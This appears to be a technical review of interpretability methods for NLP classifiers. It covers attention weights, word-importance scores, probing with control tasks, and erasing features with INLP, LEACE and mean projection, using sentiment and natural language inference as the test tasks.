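The formulas support describing the layer as a gate, but they don't show that a gate's weights are useless for explaining a prediction. If a gate lets "wooden" through and suppresses the rest of a review, its weights are informative. A more likely reason sentiment models can do without the gate is that a recurrent network has already mixed neighbouring words into each vector, so many of the vectors carry the sentiment.

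The classifier's design offers another, less interesting explanation for the NLI result. The classifier receives a weighted sum of premise vectors, so the hypothesis can affect the prediction only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the hypothesis. SNLI accuracy then falls by 41.8 points, from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is about what guessing among three labels would give, and MNLI accuracy falls to 34.5%. These results confirm that the weights carried all the classifier's information about the hypothesis, as the design guarantees, but don't show that the premise words with the highest weights were the reason for the label.

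Still, someone who had tested attention only on sentiment would have wrongly concluded that altering the weights is harmless in these NLI models too, and so would have been too pessimistic about attention. Someone who had tested LACOAT only on sentiment would have been too optimistic, because its flip rate was high there but low on MNLI. Success or failure on an easy task is therefore not a sufficient reason to trust or abandon a method for harder ones.

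### What later tests on transformers found

The recurrent models are now mainly of historical interest, and the sharp division between one text and two did not hold for BERT even in the original paper. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in fine-tuned BERT, accuracy dropped substantially on single-sequence tasks too. They point out that the gate argument doesn't apply to BERT, because each weight depends on a pair of tokens. But shuffling at test time also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and the Yelp figures show how much of the drop in accuracy can come from that alone.

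A gentler test comes from Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They replaced each attention matrix with its average over many inputs. Tokens still exchange information, but in the same pattern whatever the text says. The team froze the model and trained a small classifier on its representations, once with the original attention and once with the averages. As a harsher alternative, they let each token attend only to itself. The results for the smaller RoBERTa were:

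| Task | Original attention | Average attention | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS tagging (F1) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 (accuracy) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical acceptability, CoLA (correlation) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

NLI again depends on attention more than sentiment does, and tagging doesn't need input-specific attention at all. Replacing input-specific attention with average attention removes about a tenth of the model's advantage over chance on sentiment and about a fifth on MNLI. Both losses are much smaller than the total loss in the recurrent models. Across six encoders and six tasks, the average relative loss was 8%, and the stronger models lost more.

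CoLA has one sentence per input, yet it had the largest relative loss. The model has to judge whether the sentence is grammatical, which depends on how its words fit together. The number of texts per input is therefore only a rough guide to how much a task needs attention. Whether the label depends on relations between words probably matters more.

The MNLI score of 0.63 is also surprisingly high for a model whose tokens exchange no information. Its classifier uses a weighted pool of separately processed words, so a good part of MNLI must be solvable from word cues without carefully comparing the sentences.

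*Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021) reports a similar pattern in models built without attention. Its gMLP architecture mixes tokens using learned weights that stay the same for every input. At roughly the size of the smaller BERT, gMLP did better than a transformer on SST-2 (92.3% against 91.3%) but worse on MNLI (80.9% against 83.3%). In a longer training run, adding one small attention head per layer raised gMLP's MNLI accuracy from 83.7% to 85.9%, slightly above the transformer's 85.6%. Plots on MNLI examples showed that these heads mainly aligned words across the two sentences. Making gMLP larger also narrowed the MNLI gap without adding attention.

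Both studies confirm that attention contributes more to NLI than to sentiment in encoders, but the difference is 2 to 9 points of accuracy, not 40. Neither study tested decoder-only models.

### Scoring words on sentiment and inference

A task may need attention even if the weights are a poor guide to which words the model used. To test the weights as explanations, one can delete the highest-scoring words, or keep only those words, and see how the prediction changes. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label, defines two measures of this kind. If $m(x)$ is the model's probability for its predicted label on input $x$, and $r$ is the set of top-scoring words, then

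$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Good word-importance scores have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should weaken the model's prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to support it. The benchmark averages each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

The benchmark includes film reviews and e-SNLI, which is SNLI with human highlights. For a model that puts a recurrent network and an attention layer on top of BERT, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.097 on reviews, much better than the 0.330 for random scores. On e-SNLI they had 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on altered copies of the input, did better than random scores on both tasks, with 0.093 on reviews and 0.389 on e-SNLI.

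By this measure, attention explains sentiment better than inference, the reverse of what Vashishth and colleagues found. The position of the attention layer probably accounts for much of the difference. In the benchmark's model, BERT combines the premise and hypothesis before the attention layer averages the vectors, so the information about the hypothesis no longer depends on the attention weights. The e-SNLI inputs are also so short that three of the five cut-offs keep about three words or fewer, too few for almost any method to recover the label.

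Length also matters in Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues' *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). They compared six scoring techniques on e-SNLI, sentiment in tweets and sentiment in film reviews. To measure faithfulness, they masked words in order of importance, from none to all in steps of 10%, and computed the area under the resulting performance curve. A lower area is better because it means performance fell sooner.

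For BERT, one of the best techniques multiplied each word's vector by the gradient of the output and took the length of the result. It scored 37.05 on e-SNLI and 37.04 on tweets, compared with about 56 for random scores on both. On film reviews it scored 50.22, no better than the random 49.26. The inputs average 27 tokens for e-SNLI, 21 for tweets and 835 for reviews, so the method worked equally well on inference and on sentiment when the texts were short. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, which makes it hard for any small set of masked words to change the prediction. (BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can't have read the typical review in full.)

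The method of reducing a vector of gradients to one number affected the scores more than the task did. With the average of the entries instead of the vector's length, the same technique scored 56.98 on e-SNLI and 55.52 on tweets, about the same as random. Any comparison between sentiment and inference therefore has to hold this choice fixed, along with text length. Integrated Gradients, which LACOAT uses to select tokens, was not among the techniques compared.

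Faithfulness aside, attention in NLI models doesn't reliably pick out the words people consider important. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared attention between two recurrent encoders with the human highlights in e-SNLI, for entailed pairs only. The two matched only loosely, and much of the attention weight fell on determiners and punctuation. A simple rule that scored words by their similarity to words in the other sentence matched the highlights better. The annotators were told to skip premise words that the hypothesis repeats, so even a model that correctly checked those repetitions would have differed from them.

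### When no single word decides the label

The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is playing a banjo", assuming both describe the same moment and the man has one instrument. Swapping the two instruments gives another contradiction. If both sentences contain "guitar" or both contain "banjo", the premise entails the hypothesis. Across these four pairs, each instrument occurs equally often with each label in either sentence, so neither word by itself is evidence for a label.

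No fixed word scores can produce these four labels. Let $a=1$ if the premise has "guitar" and $a=-1$ if it has "banjo", and define $b$ in the same way for the hypothesis. Suppose that $s=w_1a+w_2b+c$ is positive for entailment and negative for contradiction. The two entailed pairs require

$$w_1+w_2+c>0\quad\text{and}\quad -w_1-w_2+c>0,$$

and adding these gives $c>0$. The two contradictions require $w_1-w_2+c<0$ and $-w_1+w_2+c<0$, which gives $c<0$. Both can't be true.

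Explanation methods compute new scores for every input, so they can still rank "guitar" and "banjo" highest for the original pair. That ranking would be correct, since changing either word changes the label, and it would do well on a deletion test. But it leaves out the reason for the label, which is that the two words name different instruments. Listing "dull, wooden" almost fully explains the label of a film review, but with a sentence pair the reader has to work out how the listed words relate and can't tell whether the model related them in the same way.

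*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tries to address this with a method called GMASK. Their example is a similar pair, with an electric guitar on stage in the premise and a banjo on the floor in the hypothesis. When they scored words individually, the top four were "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a". GMASK moved "man" and "a" down and put "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" in its most important groups.

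GMASK first shortlists ten words with a single-word method, then learns two sets of probabilities for the input: $\phi_j(g)$, that word $j$ belongs to group $g$, and $\psi(g)$, the importance of group $g$. It repeatedly keeps the words of one group, masks the others, and adjusts the probabilities so that the model's prediction stays the same. Extra terms in the objective spread each sentence's words evenly over the groups and concentrate the importance on a few groups. The final score of a word is

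$$\theta_j=\sum_g \phi_j(g)\,\psi(g).$$

On e-SNLI with BERT, deleting up to ten of the words GMASK ranked highest lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.319 on average, barely more than the 0.310 for the best single-word method. GMASK had a larger lead, 0.576 against 0.369 for the best alternative, on a degradation test, which compares the effect of removing the most important words first with that of removing the least important first. It also beat the single-word methods on both measures with BERT on paraphrase detection, another task with two sentences.

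Chen and colleagues take the deletion results as a sign that BERT relies on correlations between words. The evidence for this is indirect, because both measures use only the final ranking of single words and would come out the same if the groups were meaningless. Nor does finding "guitar" and "banjo" in one group show that BERT compared them, since the objective itself pushes words from both sentences into every group. A direct test would delete the two words separately and together and compute

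$$m(x)-m(x\setminus\{a\})-m(x\setminus\{b\})+m(x\setminus\{a,b\}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ now stand for the words themselves. The result is zero if their effects simply add up. Chen and colleagues avoided testing all word pairs because of the cost, but ten shortlisted words form at most 25 pairs across the two sentences.

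## What probes show about models trained for inference

Word scores leave out how the words relate, but researchers can use a probe to look for such a relation directly in the model's vectors. Work on tagging showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors encode a property, and work on NLI showed that encoding a property doesn't prove that the model uses it. Probing studies often make both inferences.

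### Probes that memorise words

Because a probe is trained, it may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the vectors. In tagging, if a vector identifies its word, the probe can simply memorise each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far memorisation could go. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence, so that "book" might always count as a determiner. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

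$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

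Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe had slightly lower accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but higher selectivity (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess tags even if that layer doesn't represent grammatical categories any better. The same doubt applies to any comparison of layers based only on accuracy.

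Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but it isn't a clean measure of what the vectors contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and looks little like language, the paper argues. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, and disputes that the probe alone must be responsible for such a result.

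Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction of prediction in probing. They reconstruct a model's vectors from known features of the text, then leave out one set of features and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If grammatical features still help when word identity is already a predictor, the vectors contain grammatical information beyond the word itself. They found this in BERT, so its syntactic information is probably not just a by-product of encoding word identity. Their method doesn't show whether BERT uses that information.

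### Tense and number that a model could not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether finding a property with a probe shows that the model uses it. They trained NLI models on data in which the probed property couldn't help with the task. The properties were the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of its subject, and the number of its direct object. For tense, they selected the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. Because every sentence had the same tense, tense couldn't help to distinguish entailment from contradiction. They made similar datasets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same models on random MNLI samples of equal size, in which the property varied.

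The models were sentence encoders of the kind researchers used before transformers. Each turned the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors, which a small classifier compared. The simplest, CBOW, added up the word vectors and ignored their order. The others used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, and represented the sentence by the average of the network's states, the maximum of each coordinate across them, or the last state. All started from GloVe, pretrained word vectors.

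After the NLI training, the team trained a probe with 200 hidden units on the sentence vectors. They kept the words that carried the property in the probe's test data out of its training data, so memorising words couldn't explain its accuracy. Guessing would score 50%. The probe accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Tense, varied | Tense, fixed | Subject number, varied | Subject number, fixed | Object number, varied | Object number, fixed |
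|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.36 | 82.20 | 76.55 | 75.69 | 75.49 | 74.38 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.93 | 82.79 | 79.53 | 78.81 | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.14 | 81.04 | 78.56 | 79.51 | 74.79 | 72.44 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.43 | 78.44 | 81.52 | 78.90 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

Fixing the property during training lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by 2.6 at most. Suppose someone had probed only the ordinary CBOW model, found 82% for tense, and concluded that it relied on tense to judge entailment. The model trained only on past-tense pairs also reaches 82%, and it had no reason to learn to rely on tense. If the accuracy is the same with and without a need for the property, it can't be evidence of need. (The ordinary models may still have used tense. The probe just can't settle it.)

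The control is imperfect because an automatic parser selected the sentences, and its labels matched the standard probing benchmark's only 88% to 89% of the time. Some sentences with another tense or number were probably included, but that seems too little variation to explain why the accuracies stayed almost the same.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained CBOW on all of MNLI from random word vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell from 83.74% to 60.14%. Little in NLI training would remove the information GloVe already contained. But pretraining wasn't the whole explanation, because probes still recovered tense with 61% to 64% accuracy from models that started with random vectors, and holding tense constant again changed the accuracies by less than two points.

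An artificial task showed that models can also encode pure noise. The inputs were strings of letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The team inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe on the trained BiLSTM detected the "c" considerably better than chance, although it had no connection with the label. Models with fewer hidden units (the range was 10 to 600) encoded less of this irrelevant information.

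Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work, but the problem is probably worse in those models. BERT and Llama retain much more from pretraining than a set of word vectors does, and Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers per vector to store it in. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in 32 encoder, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to recover which word depends on which in a sentence, then checked how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Their main probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in the models' scores, and the relation wasn't statistically significant. Thirty-two models are too few to rule out a modest relation, but high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee good grammatical judgement.

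### Two properties that determine the label

*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) takes a property that inference does need from natural logic, which derives entailments from word substitutions. For example, "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" entails the same sentence with "raspberries" in place of "fruit". Two properties determine whether such an entailment holds.

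The lexical relation is the relation between the swapped words. Raspberries are a kind of fruit, written raspberries $\sqsubseteq$ fruit. The relation can hold in one direction, in the other, or not at all. Context monotonicity is a property of the rest of the sentence, which one can treat as a function $f$ with a gap for the word. A context is upward monotone if a broader word preserves truth and downward monotone if a narrower one does:

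$$\text{upward: if } X\sqsubseteq Y,\ f(X)\text{ entails }f(Y);\qquad \text{downward: if } Y\sqsubseteq X,\ f(X)\text{ entails }f(Y).$$

"I ate ___ for breakfast" is upward monotone, since eating raspberries entails eating fruit. Adding "not" makes the context downward monotone, which reverses the direction of entailment. To predict the label, a model has to combine the context's monotonicity with the relation between the inserted words. Knowing only that a context is downward monotone gives no information about the label.

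Rozanova and colleagues built the NLI-XY dataset from such substitutions. Its 5,356 test pairs share no contexts or word pairs with the training data. Their linear probes took the final-layer vectors of the two swapped words as input. They adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task because these properties belong to a context or a pair of words. Each context or word pair received a random label that stayed the same wherever that context or pair recurred. They reported the accuracy of the most selective probe.

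The team tested two larger models, RoBERTa and BART (which has an encoder and a decoder), both fine-tuned on MNLI, and the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. They also tested a version of each with extra training on HELP, a dataset designed to balance upward and downward contexts. Always guessing the most common label would score 51% for monotonicity and 40% for the lexical relation.

| Model | Monotonicity probe | Lexical relation probe | NLI accuracy on NLI-XY | NLI accuracy on MED |
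|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 59 | 84 | 59.01 | 46.10 |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 84 | 76 | 80.68 | 78.22 |
| BART | 70 | 64 | 60.59 | 46.54 |
| BART + HELP | 73 | 70 | 79.34 | 77.16 |
| BERT | 73 | 51 | 49.09 | 49.38 |
| BERT + HELP | 73 | 51 | 44.79 | 46.13 |

MED is a separate, manually curated test of monotonicity reasoning.

RoBERTa's errors fit its probe results well. When RoBERTa had not been trained on HELP, the probe could recover the lexical relation but hardly any monotonicity, and Rozanova and colleagues found that MNLI-trained models treated downward contexts as if they were upward. A model that identified every lexical relation correctly but treated every context as upward would be right on all 2,708 upward pairs and on the 516 downward pairs with unrelated words, for a score of 60.2%. RoBERTa and BART scored 59.0% and 60.6%. Never answering "entailment" would also score about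 59.5%, so the breakdown of errors is needed to tell the two strategies apart. Training on HELP raised both RoBERTa's monotonicity accuracy and its NLI-XY score by more than 20 points.

Rozanova and colleagues see the correspondence as strong support for the view that models need an explicit representation of monotonicity. The other results fit this view less well. HELP raised BART's NLI-XY score by 19 points but its monotonicity accuracy by only three. BERT matched the improved BART's monotonicity accuracy but scored 30 points lower on NLI-XY. BERT's weak lexical relation accuracy may explain this, since the label depends on both monotonicity and lexical relation. Across the six models, the correlation between monotonicity accuracy and NLI-XY score is about 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few data points.

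The finding that RoBERTa hardly encodes monotonicity also depends on which tokens are probed. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) probed [CLS] instead of the swapped words. For the same MNLI-trained RoBERTa, they reached 75% on monotonicity, up from 59%, and 80% on the lexical relation. The type of probe also differed, so position may not account for the whole change. Still, the model scored only 57% on the inferences themselves, so some information about monotonicity reached the classification head without leading to correct answers.

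The probe may also have detected negation words such as "not" rather than monotonicity. These words recur across contexts, so detecting them would be enough to label many downward contexts correctly. The control task wouldn't reveal this, because it gives random labels to whole contexts, not to the words in them. Sentences with "every" would make a better test. "Every child ate fruit" is downward monotone for "child" but upward monotone for "fruit", so detecting "every" isn't enough to classify both correctly. Another test is to remove the properties from [CLS] to see whether the model uses them, but this barely changed RoBERTa's NLI-XY scores, even after HELP training, when the model should have needed both properties.

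### Layer order in encoders and decoders

The best-known conclusion from tagging probes is Tenney and colleagues' finding that BERT encodes part of speech in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, though useful part-of-speech information was also spread over several layers. Niu, Lu and Penn also considered token position, training rounds and random seeds in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They found stronger regularities than the layer order, and doubt that depth is the best way to explain BERT.

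The layer profile carries over to decoder-only models, at least for word forms. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and DeBERTa to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they predicted a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, including tense and number. In English, linear probes predicted inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer of every model. Lemma accuracy started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in DeBERTa, an encoder, where it fell from about 90% to 30%.

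Inflection thus has no early peak in either architecture. A word's spelling usually shows its inflection, so the model doesn't need to compute it from context. The decline in lemma accuracy also makes layers harder to compare, because a control task based on words gets harder as words become harder to identify. Selectivity for tense could then rise with depth even if the model represented tense equally well in every layer.

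In large language models, too, part-of-speech information extends beyond the early layers. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that further training raised POS-probe accuracy by about 1.5 points at layer 32, the last one probed, but hardly changed it at layers 0 and 4. Agarwal and colleagues found that probes for sentence structure did best in the first half of the network in most of the models whose layer profiles they plotted.

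Probes for properties of a whole problem tend to reach their highest accuracy in later layers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) probed for whether a mathematical problem is solvable, and accuracy typically peaked in the middle-to-late layers, at layer 16 of 32 in LLaMA-8B and layer 18 in Qwen-4B. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. These probes did best between the middle and the last layer, and the analysis used layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3 and layer 21 of 28 in a second model. A researcher who probes only the last layer, as is natural with a fine-tuned BERT classifier, could miss the layer where a decoder-only model's information is easiest to read.

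These results roughly agree with the order in BERT, but they come from different models, datasets and probes. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus for large language models, but its own geometric analysis only partly confirms this. Semantic properties can also be detectable early. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B reached 87% at layer 0, using only the average of the input embeddings. The depth at which a probe succeeds may therefore depend more on how much the words alone reveal than on whether the property is grammatical or semantic. Word cues also solve part of MNLI, so an NLI probe needs the same layer-0 average as a baseline.

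None of these decoder studies traced monotonicity, the lexical relation or the NLI label through the layers. Rozanova and colleagues probed only final-layer vectors of encoders and BART. The closest evidence on depth comes from a different method applied to one encoder, RoBERTa, whose clusters aligned with inference labels in later layers than with sentiment labels. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) went back to BERT to test claims about layers, using POS tagging, sentiment and question answering. One reason it gives is that decoder models are better suited to open-ended tasks, which are hard to break down linguistically. NLI would avoid that difficulty, since a decoder-only model can answer with one of three labels.

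Such a study couldn't simply reuse the word positions from the encoder experiments. The context for "fruit" is upward in "Fruit was served at breakfast" and downward in "Fruit was banned at breakfast". If the text before these sentences is identical, a decoder-only model can't tell them apart at "Fruit", because the verb comes later. By the time the model reaches the swapped word in the hypothesis or the last prompt token, it has read the whole premise, so either position could carry the information. A probe on the premise word alone would fail on these pairs even if the model handled monotonicity perfectly.

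## Removing a feature to see whether an inference model uses it

Changing a model's vectors might settle whether the model uses a property, which probe accuracy can't do. If a model relies on part of speech for a task, deleting part of speech from its vectors should make it worse at that task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general test and got mostly sensible results on word prediction in BERT. Another team ran the test on NLI and deleted both properties that determine the label, but the model's accuracy stayed the same.

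### Projecting a property out of the vectors

Amnesic probing starts with an ordinary linear probe. For a property with two values, the probe scores a vector $\mathbf{h}$ by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, so it uses only the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{w}$. A projection takes that part away:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

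Now $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}'=0$ for every input, and this probe can no longer tell the two values apart. A different probe might still succeed along another direction. The procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common value. After $n$ rounds the whole effect is one matrix,

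$$P=I-(R_1+\dots+R_n),$$

where $R_k$ projects onto the directions of the $k$-th probe. The researcher feeds $P\mathbf{h}$ to the rest of the model in place of $\mathbf{h}$, without retraining anything, and reruns the task.

For example, two nouns might have the vectors $(7,1)$ and $(-1,7)$, and two verbs the vectors $(1,-7)$ and $(-7,-1)$. A probe with weights $\mathbf{w}=(3,4)$ gives both nouns a score of 25 and both verbs a score of −25. Since $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ is also 25, the projection subtracts $(3,4)$ from each noun and adds it to each verb. This moves the first noun and the first verb to $(4,-3)$, and the second noun and the second verb to $(-4,3)$, so no classifier can separate nouns from verbs. The two points still differ, and that difference might encode something else, such as whether the text is about sport or finance. A model that used only the topic would be unaffected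 by the projection, but a model that used part of speech would fail.

Any damage to a vector can lower a model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. First, they removed the same number of random directions, which should do less harm than removing the property if the model uses that property. Second, they gave the correct tags back as extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from the missing tags and not from other information removed with them.

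### What word prediction in BERT depends on

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from the last layer of the smaller BERT. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was 94%. All figures except the counts are per cent:

| Property | Number of values | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
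|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 41 | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| POS, fine-grained | 45 | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| POS, coarse | 12 | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information did a good deal of damage, and removing phrase boundaries did none, although probes found both easily. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them by the final layer.

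They also tested BERT with the target word hidden. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction scores by 8.7 points on nouns and 11.7 on verbs, but by 65.7 on determiners and 73.7 on conjunctions. BERT replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". Inference often depends on function words, so part of speech may matter there too, but a word-prediction test can't establish that.

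The layer results don't fit the order that Tenney and colleagues found with probes. When the word was visible to BERT, removing coarse tags did the most damage at layer 11 (41 points), though a probe could read the tags from every layer. When the word was hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. After Elazar and colleagues deleted the tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered them with a loss of only 6 to 13 points. The later layers must have rebuilt the tags from traces that no linear probe had found, or from the special tokens, which the projection did not change.

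Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) had trouble reproducing the part-of-speech result in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They had to remove 765 INLP directions to erase fine-grained tags, which lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so by the test's criterion BERT does not use fine-grained part of speech.

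The random control was probably too harsh, however, because it matched the number of directions INLP removed but not the amount of information. BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 765 random directions leaves almost nothing. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them leaves more. In the hidden-word version of the experiment, removing 900 of them lowered the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions) by only 440, whereas removing 900 random ones would have left nothing.

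Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got a clearer answer from two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection uses no probe. It computes the average vector for each tag and projects out the difference between that average and the average of everything else, which removes at most one direction per tag. LEACE also works from the labels in a single step, and it provably removes all linear information about the property. When 45 directions were removed, word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4% under mean projection and 71.0% under LEACE, compared with about 94% when the 45 directions were random. For coarse tags, the figures were 86.9% and 90.2%. BERT therefore seems to use part of speech to predict words, but the effect is a fraction of what INLP suggested. These figures come from single runs on BERT, and the team did not test inference.

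### Deleting the properties that decide an inference

Nobody knows in advance how much part of speech should matter for predicting a word, so Rozanova and colleagues used a task where the features that should matter are known. In their NLI-XY dataset, context monotonicity and the lexical relation between the swapped words together determine the label. They used INLP to remove each property separately from the final [CLS] vector, then the six combinations of the two as a single property, and finally the entailment label. The table gives the results for two versions of the larger RoBERTa, both with extra training on HELP. Changes are in points.

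| Model | Removed | Probe accuracy before | Change | NLI accuracy before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI + HELP | Lexical relation | 80.58 | −40.35 | 79.79 | +0.06 |
| MNLI + HELP | Monotonicity | 87.65 | −46.22 | 79.79 | −0.09 |
| MNLI + HELP | Both, combined | 64.48 | −43.95 | 79.79 | +0.32 |
| MNLI + HELP | Entailment label | 78.05 | −37.49 | 79.79 | −1.57 |
| "Double-finetuning" | Lexical relation | 62.70 | −36.49 | 80.04 | +0.11 |
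| "Double-finetuning" | Monotonicity | 89.79 | −43.28 | 80.19 | 0.00 |
| "Double-finetuning" | Both, combined | 57.64 | −49.56 | 80.08 | −1.67 |
| "Double-finetuning" | Entailment label | 82.80 | −24.94 | 80.19 | −16.53 |

The removals appeared to work when checked with probes, but NLI accuracy changed by less than two points in seven of the eight tests.

The model may rely on shortcuts instead of either property, though Rozanova and colleagues think this unlikely because it would have had to learn both properties and then not use them. The intervention may instead come too late. By the last layer, the model may have already combined monotonicity and lexical relation into an answer. The two properties would then remain in [CLS] unused, much as phrase boundaries may in BERT.

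Either account would explain the first three rows for each model, but not why the MNLI + HELP model stayed accurate after the entailment label was removed. The model's answers have to be in [CLS], however it reaches them, and they matched the correct label on four pairs out of five. Deleting everything that distinguishes entailed pairs from the rest should therefore have lowered accuracy towards chance. It didn't, so the procedure must have left information that the classification head could still read.

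Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too little. It removes only a few directions per round for a property with two or three values, and the vectors of the larger RoBERTa have 1,024 dimensions with a lot of redundancy. Removing a few random directions never affected NLI accuracy, so this usual control isn't informative here. If they are right, Elazar and colleagues' conclusion about phrase boundaries is also doubtful, because it rests on a property with two values. But the small number of directions can't be the whole explanation. Removing 12 directions with mean projection lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy by seven points, while removing 12 random ones lowered it by less than a tenth of a point.

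The remaining information could also be in a form that linear probes miss, such as whether two coordinates have the same sign. Rozanova and colleagues discount this, arguing that the final classification layer is linear and couldn't use such information. But RoBERTa's standard head has a nonlinear layer before the final one, so this possibility remains open.

The double-finetuned model suggests that INLP also stopped too early. Suppose a removal gives all six combinations of monotonicity and lexical relation the same average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Each combination $g$ has a single correct label, so the average over entailed pairs is

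$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{entailed}}=\sum_{g} p(g\mid\text{entailed})\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_g=\boldsymbol{\mu},$$

and the same holds for the other pairs. No linear classifier can then gain anything from the vectors, whether it looks for monotonicity, the lexical relation or the label. A complete linear removal of the combined property therefore removes the label as well. In this model, removing the label cost 16.53 points and removing the combined property cost 1.67, so the second removal was very likely incomplete, even though its probe had dropped to 8% accuracy.

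Mean projection gives all the classes the same average by design, and with six classes it needs to remove at most five directions. Running it, or LEACE, on NLI-XY would take little compute, and the result would be much easier to interpret. If accuracy stayed high even then, the head would have to be using something nonlinear. Results from a decoder-only model would be easier still to interpret, because its output layer scores each possible next token linearly. If the feature were completely removed from the vector that enters this layer, the average score difference between "entailment" and "neutral" would be the same for entailed pairs as for the others.

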